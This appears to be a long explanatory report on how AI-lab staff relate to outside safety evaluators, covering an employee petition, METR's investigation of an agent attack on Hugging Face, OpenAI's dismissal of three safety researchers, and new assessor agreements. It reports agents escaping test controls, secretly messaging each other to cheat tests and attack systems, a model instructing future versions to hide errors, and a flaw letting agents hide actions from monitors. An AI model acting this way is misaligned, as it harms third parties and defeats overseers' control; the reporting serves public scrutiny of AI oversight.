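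The signatories also disagreed about the government's role, which matters more for outside evaluation. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised part of the Right to Warn letter in 2024, signed this petition but hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". He wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right focus.

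Several signers feared that a badly designed slowdown would make things worse. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he would rather have a carefully planned attempt than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many pause proposals would concentrate power in a few hands. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also warned about bad implementation, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

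Opinions on China also differed. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with it on safety, but Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

The petition's wording was broad enough for people with different concerns about AI to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean addressing today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, and thought this was a good way to get more signatures. But the ambiguity makes each signature less informative. Soares also doubted that stronger oversight would solve the problem at all, so someone can be extremely worried about AI and still expect little from evaluators.

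### How cheap it was to sign

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders were among the first 1,134 signatories, as were OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies then endorsed the petition. Sam Altman was not on that first list but told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

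OpenAI employees who signed were therefore supporting a text their company had helped to write, unlike the 15 who backed SB 1047 in 2024. This probably explains some of the rise in OpenAI's signing rate, from about 0.9% then to 3.3%, though growing alarm about AI and better organisation may also have contributed.

Critics thought it was easy for the companies as well. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky pointed out that the leaders who signed "could just stop", The Next Web reported. Others suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Employees who own equity would benefit too, but this seems unlikely to have been the main motive of people who wrote about their fear of catastrophe.

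Approval from company leaders can also pressure staff to sign. There is little evidence of that here, because only about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the end of the first day, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter to reinstate Altman.

Signing was probably harder for staff at Google and especially Meta. The comments are slight evidence of this, since 23% of Meta's signers publicly explained their decision, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. People may sign a petition without much thought when their employer backs it, while those whose chief executive is attacking "doom" in the press may sign only if they care enough to have something to say. But Meta's signers left only 14 comments, so the difference could also come from a few colleagues who encouraged each other to write.

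## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI staff could sign Pacing the Frontier fairly safely because their company had helped to write it, but working closely with outside evaluators may be riskier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers helped METR investigate how the company's AI agents had attacked another business. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's main technical contact. The three believe they were dismissed because of their safety work, but OpenAI denies this.

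### The attack and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues about how to cheat on their tests.

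Some OpenAI employees blamed executives who put speed first. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

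The reporters saw messages from this exchange, so it is stronger evidence than most anonymous complaints, but two people are too few to show how common the worry was. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other systems, though OpenAI had the largest known number of incidents.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, planning to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data, and for two more in mid-August, to fill gaps they had pointed out.

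Until the last visit, the investigators had worked with about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit it gave them 1,196, which covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI could have refused, and METR would then have had to publish a weaker report.

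OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. The three investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they handed much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes, and could not rule out that they had sometimes been deceptive. Mother Jones fairly described the result as "not exactly a complete study", and METR had itself called it "brief" in the title.

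The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six of these resembled questions METR had already proposed publicly. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour.

The agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans to fix the problem. METR therefore did not examine whether the two employees who had warned about monitoring were right.

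The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them it had locked the model away and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls during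 editing. The investigators did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, though it drew on their work.

Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth, and METR found many of them forthcoming. Some of what they told METR went beyond the seven questions. Several mentioned that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which OpenAI also disclosed at a security conference. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with each other in some situations, which might explain their behaviour.

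Helping METR was part of the job for at least some of these researchers, but an employee who resented the visit could have answered as briefly as possible.

### Three dismissals on one afternoon

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026 by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, describes their work at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni worked on the investigation and the same monitoring problem, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

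Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also tests the labs' models. The two were therefore probably keener on outside evaluation than most of their colleagues.

In September, The Information published an article about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Wall Street Journal described what happened next in a story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

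OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had been messaging an outside AI safety researcher on Signal with automatic message deletion turned on. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

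The Free Press Journal and Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026) identify the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the hack for METR. He and the three dismissed researchers deny any leak. Greenblatt had read unredacted transcripts with OpenAI's permission, but the seven questions did not cover how the company designs its new models. An employee who was free to discuss the hack with him could therefore still have acted improperly by discussing Astra, though nobody has published evidence that any of the dismissed researchers did so.

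OpenAI seems to have given the three researchers different reasons for their dismissal. The table shows what each reports, based on their letter, posts and interviews.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, later described as contact through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
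| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Jasmine Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing, which could suggest that he was fired for helping an evaluator. He later told The Wall Street Journal that the complaint was about unsanctioned channels. OpenAI may therefore have objected to his use of Signal and not to his contact with METR, in which case colleagues could still safely talk to evaluators through approved channels.

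Wang's case has no obvious connection with evaluators. By her account, an executive had given her access to an inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. The executive's emails appeared unmarked among her own. She says she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI could presumably check much of this in its records, but it has not publicly confirmed or denied her account.

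### OpenAI's case

OpenAI has always said that it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. Its first statement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, accused them of acting "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They added that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

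OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Exame reported that OpenAI later said Signal was not an authorised app, but that using it was only one of the reasons for the dismissals.

The three researchers' letter mentioned neither Signal nor the phone inspections, so people who read it on 8 October could not have known that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outsider. OpenAI has not confirmed that this is the further breach it had in mind. Disappearing messages can be a sensible precaution against hackers or a way to hide something. Because the messages have been deleted, the researchers may now be unable to prove they were harmless, even if they were.

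OpenAI also had good reasons to worry about leaks. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Frenkel and colleagues reported that outside security researchers had found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI at first ignored the researchers' warnings. Critics who want a lab to take security more seriously should expect it to enforce its confidentiality rules.

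OpenAI had not obviously tried to silence the three before, either. While he still worked there, Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. If OpenAI had wanted to punish public criticism, it could have acted sooner. However, general warnings about AI probably bother a lab less than the possibility of an outsider learning how its next model works.

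Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni at first claimed that the company had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). After The Wall Street Journal's story, he wrote that part of him hoped it was only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). A badly executed investigation would fit the known facts at least as well as deliberate retaliation. OpenAI's own account would too, if the company has evidence it hasn't shown.

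As of early December 2026, OpenAI seems not to have disclosed which policies the three researchers broke, what information they mishandled, who received it or whether this did any harm. It has not said whether all three did the same thing. The source of The Information's article is also unknown. The three deny being the source and argue that the article damaged their efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

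OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they generally keep employment matters private. That is a reasonable basis for withholding details from the public, but not from the three researchers, who have never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. The company's lawyers may have feared such a document would end up in court.

### The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had previously dismissed a safety researcher over contact with outsiders. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and also Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had spent time on the safety team. The Information reported that both had allegedly leaked information, but that it was unclear what they had leaked.

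According to Aschenbrenner, whose account Mowshowitz summarises, OpenAI accused him of leaking a document that he had shared six months earlier. He says that in interviews before his dismissal, OpenAI asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. If he reports those questions accurately, they are stronger evidence of a hidden motive than anything public about the 2026 dismissals.

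In both cases OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing information with outsiders, and the researchers denied that it was confidential or that they had leaked secrets. But OpenAI told Aschenbrenner which document it objected to, and even that his security memo to the board had counted against him. Mowshowitz suggests that this explanation made OpenAI look worse, which may have affected how it handled the later case. This is a guess, but it would help explain why OpenAI told Korbak and his colleagues so little.

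Korbak's position also differed from Aschenbrenner's because OpenAI had asked Korbak to work with METR, while Aschenbrenner had chosen to ask outsiders for comments on his ideas. A dismissal like Aschenbrenner's might make staff avoid outsiders altogether, but someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions cannot do that.

Two sets of dismissals in two and a half years can't show how risky such contact usually is. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. This is probably true, and most of those contacts never make the news.

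### The letter of 8 October

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at the company. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do three things:

1. Keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending or shrinking its work with METR.
2. Preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and not go ahead with developments that would weaken it further while safety depends on it.
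3. Continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside safety organisations.

Readable reasoning matters to outside evaluators as well as to OpenAI's own staff. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack relied on about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents wrote down what they were thinking. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, an evaluator with the same access will learn less.

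In the letter, the three researchers also urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. Research leaders, however, wrote that the policies on sensitive information were "clear". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no specific rule about what METR's contact could discuss, or on which app.

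Clear rules about what staff may share would help, regardless of who is right about the dismissals. A week after the letter, Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR, but made exceptions for categories it thought were especially likely to leak, such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. An Anthropic employee who described a new model design to METR would still break the rules, but would know that beforehand.

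In a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the three researchers published their letter, an unnamed OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI added that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. The statement did not set out any rules for staff.

Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out". Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it, and thought that clear rules for staff would be an important early test. OpenAI's later actions are better evidence than the memo. The three had feared that OpenAI would cut METR off, but it did not, and in November it named METR as one of four outside assessors.

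### Evidence of a chilling effect

The claim that the dismissals have frightened OpenAI's staff comes almost entirely from people who no longer work there. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They gave no examples, perhaps to protect people, so it is unclear whether colleagues told them this or they inferred it. Wang wrote that they were hearing about "vague rumors" spreading inside the company to discredit them, so some current employees were evidently still willing to talk, at least to friends.

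Wang has made the most direct link with evaluation. The Hans India quotes her worry that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", which is a prediction, though a well-informed one.

Mowshowitz collected public posts by two other former employees. Pamela Mishkin argued that embedded evaluation works only if safety researchers can trust both executives and evaluators. She called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the labs' commitments. That claim goes further than the evidence, but her point about trust holds even if OpenAI had no such intention. Girish Sastry complained that OpenAI gives vague explanations and expects people to forget about them, which describes the company's behavior rather than its staff's reactions.

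When Mowshowitz wrote about the dismissals, people at OpenAI had not commented on them beyond the company's official replies. They may have been afraid, but they may also not have known the facts, have thought the company was right, or have been told by lawyers to say nothing. Anthropic employees had publicly backed Jacob Coxon when he resigned a month earlier, but defending people whom your employer has just accused of misconduct is much harder, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are braver or freer to speak.

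David Robinson spoke out that week after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken" and argued that its habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems guarantees failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with the dismissals. His essay shows that a senior safety employee was deeply unhappy, but not that he had been afraid to talk to evaluators.

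Complaints about fear at OpenAI also predate the dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. If OpenAI's researchers seem guarded with an evaluator in 2027, the events of October 2026 may be only part of the reason.

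Even so, the dismissals probably had some effect. Staff now know that the security team may ask to look at their personal phones. They also know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed over how he did it, and OpenAI hasn't told them what he should have done differently. A cautious employee might stick to official channels and copy in a manager. That would protect company secrets, but it would also make it harder to tell an evaluator something the manager doesn't want to hear. This would happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals, as long as it didn't share them with staff.

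The effect is probably strongest among the few dozen or few hundred people who deal with evaluators or work on sensitive models, and a survey of the whole company might miss it. Outside assessors could look for it more directly by publishing how many OpenAI employees they asked to interview, how many refused, and how many wanted a manager in the room. METR's nine conversations in the summer of 2026 are a rough baseline, although METR did not report whether anyone refused.

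## OpenAI's rules for outside assessors, November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to a similar pledge Dario Amodei had just made for Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, which it calls assessors. The agreements restrict which employees the assessors may talk to and, in at least one case, what they may publish from those conversations.

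### From the pledge to the agreements

Besides the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had earlier let METR and Redwood Research each send one researcher to test the system that monitors its AI agents, between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

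METR had even less freedom in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran through an API. METR (2026) stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should do it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, singles out the principle that gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke its own safety rules, where it would mostly protect the company.

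On 29 September, Apollo Research, one of the future assessors, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also said that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access", but it accepted less in November.

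OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. Altman told a conference that day that outside opinions on safety would be "increasingly important and valuable". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord has no provision for employee-like access, so it is much easier to satisfy than the pledge.

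### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Only Apollo seems to have published the size of its team.

| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, relevant training code and data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two public reports, which OpenAI can redact |
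| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's models, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents, approved staff | One report, which OpenAI can redact, with no results on internal-only models |
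| Goodfire | – | Faults that show up inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to defeat the controls on itself or its successors. The team will check whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use at OpenAI, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. There is some evidence for the concern. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recalls OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

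Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because much of the evidence about how a lab trains its models could also count as intellectual property.

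METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it can look for failures nobody at OpenAI has thought of. But OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the work is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones points out that METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of the monitoring system, but they have not agreed on its scope.

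The third assessor's terms are the easiest to examine because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

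Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. This is a serious restriction, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought sounded a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. An OpenAI engineer who enjoys working with Goodfire may just value its help with debugging, so the engineer's cooperation would be weak evidence of support for outside scrutiny.

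### How an employee's knowledge can reach the public

Apollo has published the most about how it may use what employees tell it. Under its agreement, information has to pass through several stages:

1. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can suggest candidates.
2. If Apollo wants to speak to someone who is not on the approved list, it can ask OpenAI. If such a person approaches Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.
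3. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently.
4. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
5. OpenAI can then ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

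Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a weekend during a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it could publish the failure without an attestation, subject to redactions. If the run fell outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for the records or for an attestation. If OpenAI refused both, readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

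According to Apollo's summary, these terms bar OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The summary mentions no such limit on refusing an attestation.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring confirmation, because an employee can misremember, exaggerate or know only part of the story, and it is better to discover this before a report is published. But a company's formal answers can also be wrong, as Anthropic found in 2025 when METR questioned one of its checklist answers. An attestation is therefore most useful when an evaluator can compare it with documents and with what several employees remember.

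Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI staff use at work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Access would help assessors compare what staff tell them with what staff wrote before they knew an assessor would ask. Von Arx also said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to them.

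She may have meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI promises researchers "who can provide context" in its descriptions of those two projects. Its description of METR's project lists records but no people. In its general statement, though, OpenAI also mentions discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs, so METR and Goodfire may also have some contact with staff.

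### Does this keep Altman's promise?

All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October thought the agreements fell short of the pledge. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that auditors need employee-level access, and that hiring them for a specific job would defeat the purpose. Mowshowitz, who reproduces all three statements, summarises their shared objection as a concern that the rules make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

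Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI dismissed Balesni on 1 October, so by his account the bargaining had begun within three weeks of the pledge. His story also suggests there may have been a split between staff who took Altman's words literally and whoever was negotiating for OpenAI. But it is one person's recollection, and his colleagues may have had no answer because they weren't involved in the talks.

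The three researchers are not neutral, because they had just lost their jobs and Balesni had helped found Apollo, but other sources support their main point. Transluce, which needs OpenAI's goodwill for its next project, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo also said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

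Although "employee-like" is a vague phrase, it is hard to find a reading of it that these agreements satisfy. OpenAI could fairly say that many of its own employees can't see its most sensitive model designs, but an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking for each colleague's name to be added to a list.

OpenAI did not directly dispute this in its reply. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, the frontier assurances lead, who heads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive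 tools and models.

The industry has no agreed standard for embedded work, as Raila says, but OpenAI did not need one to know what Altman had promised. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams had.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably to stop assessors from moving straight to a competitor. ITPro also reported that California sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers would want to know what staff were telling outsiders. But this doesn't show that legal fears produced the approved list, which OpenAI must have drafted before the announcement.

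### Narrow pilots as a first step

Some critics of the terms still welcomed the agreements. Nathan Calvin, who has worked on AI legislation for the nonprofit Encode, found METR's project extremely narrow. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin also thought the collaborations were reasonable and would be a good first step towards broader ones. Mowshowitz agreed, and gave OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to do anything.

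Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. A small project lets both sides test the security arrangements before an outsider sees anything more sensitive. The right to discuss restrictions publicly also improves on that summer's monitoring exercise.

But a narrow scope can also make the results useless. By 4 December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale doubted Apollo could reach a definitive result with such limited access.

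TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research of why the missing data can matter. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, but outsiders need training data and logs to tell whether the company trained it to pass that particular test.

Mowshowitz instead complained that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Staff could probably help most with that question, because they know whether people skipped a required review or ignored a warning, which a model's transcripts may not show.

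The next agreements will be a better test of whether this is a first step. After their pilot, OpenAI and Transluce plan to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models and including information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI drops that plan or keeps the same restrictions, Korbak's interpretation will look stronger.

### Employees who want to help

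The rules are probably an improvement for employees on the approved list. An engineer on the list can show that the company approved a conversation with an assessor, which helps after Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR. The attestation rule may also protect that engineer from becoming the public source of a damaging claim, because the claim would rest on OpenAI's statement or on independent evidence.

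The arrangement offers employees less protection from managers. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few people on the list knew the fact, the company could easily guess who had mentioned it. A cautious employee might therefore stick to what is already in the documents, which an assessor could read without an interview.

Staff who are not on the list are worse off, because they can't discuss a concern with Apollo privately. Apollo must first bring in OpenAI. Asking to join the list would reveal that they want to talk. Apollo could suggest adding them, but it may not know they have anything useful to say. Staff can still take serious concerns to the Safety and Security Committee or to the authorities, but many useful remarks are too small for that, such as a hunch that a test is easier than it looks.

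OpenAI researchers volunteered remarks of this kind to METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Under the rules that apply to Apollo, an approved employee could still volunteer one, but Apollo would have to get it confirmed or find evidence for it before publishing it. An employee who isn't on the approved list might never get the chance to make such a remark.

The rules also make staff cooperation harder to interpret. If Apollo reports that everyone it interviewed was open and helpful, that may be because OpenAI selected them. If Apollo interviews only a handful of people, others may have been unwilling, or OpenAI may not have approved them. Counts of the unlisted employees who approached an assessor, and of those who withdrew on learning that OpenAI would have to know, would be much better evidence of what staff want. Apollo might be able to publish those numbers under its right to describe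 the conditions of its work, if it keeps count.

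## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know much less about how staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI regard independent evaluation than they do about staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta let METR examine their best internal models in early 2026, but xAI did not take part. These were company decisions and don't necessarily reflect what staff think. Employees who have protested publicly have mostly done so about other issues, such as military contracts, workplace tracking and xAI's chatbot, Grok.

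### METR's four-company risk report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best basis for comparing the labs, because four of them went through roughly the same process at the same time. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered its questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

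The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier contracts had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information.

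METR credited staff at each company, including Google and Meta, with "substantial effort" in working out a process that had no template. It doesn't say how many staff were involved, what jobs they had or whether they volunteered.

The report can't show which lab's staff were the most cooperative, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. However, METR has placed people inside Anthropic and OpenAI to test how those companies monitor their AI agents, while its website features no such test at Google or Meta. METR said in the risk report that it was keen to do similar work with other companies.

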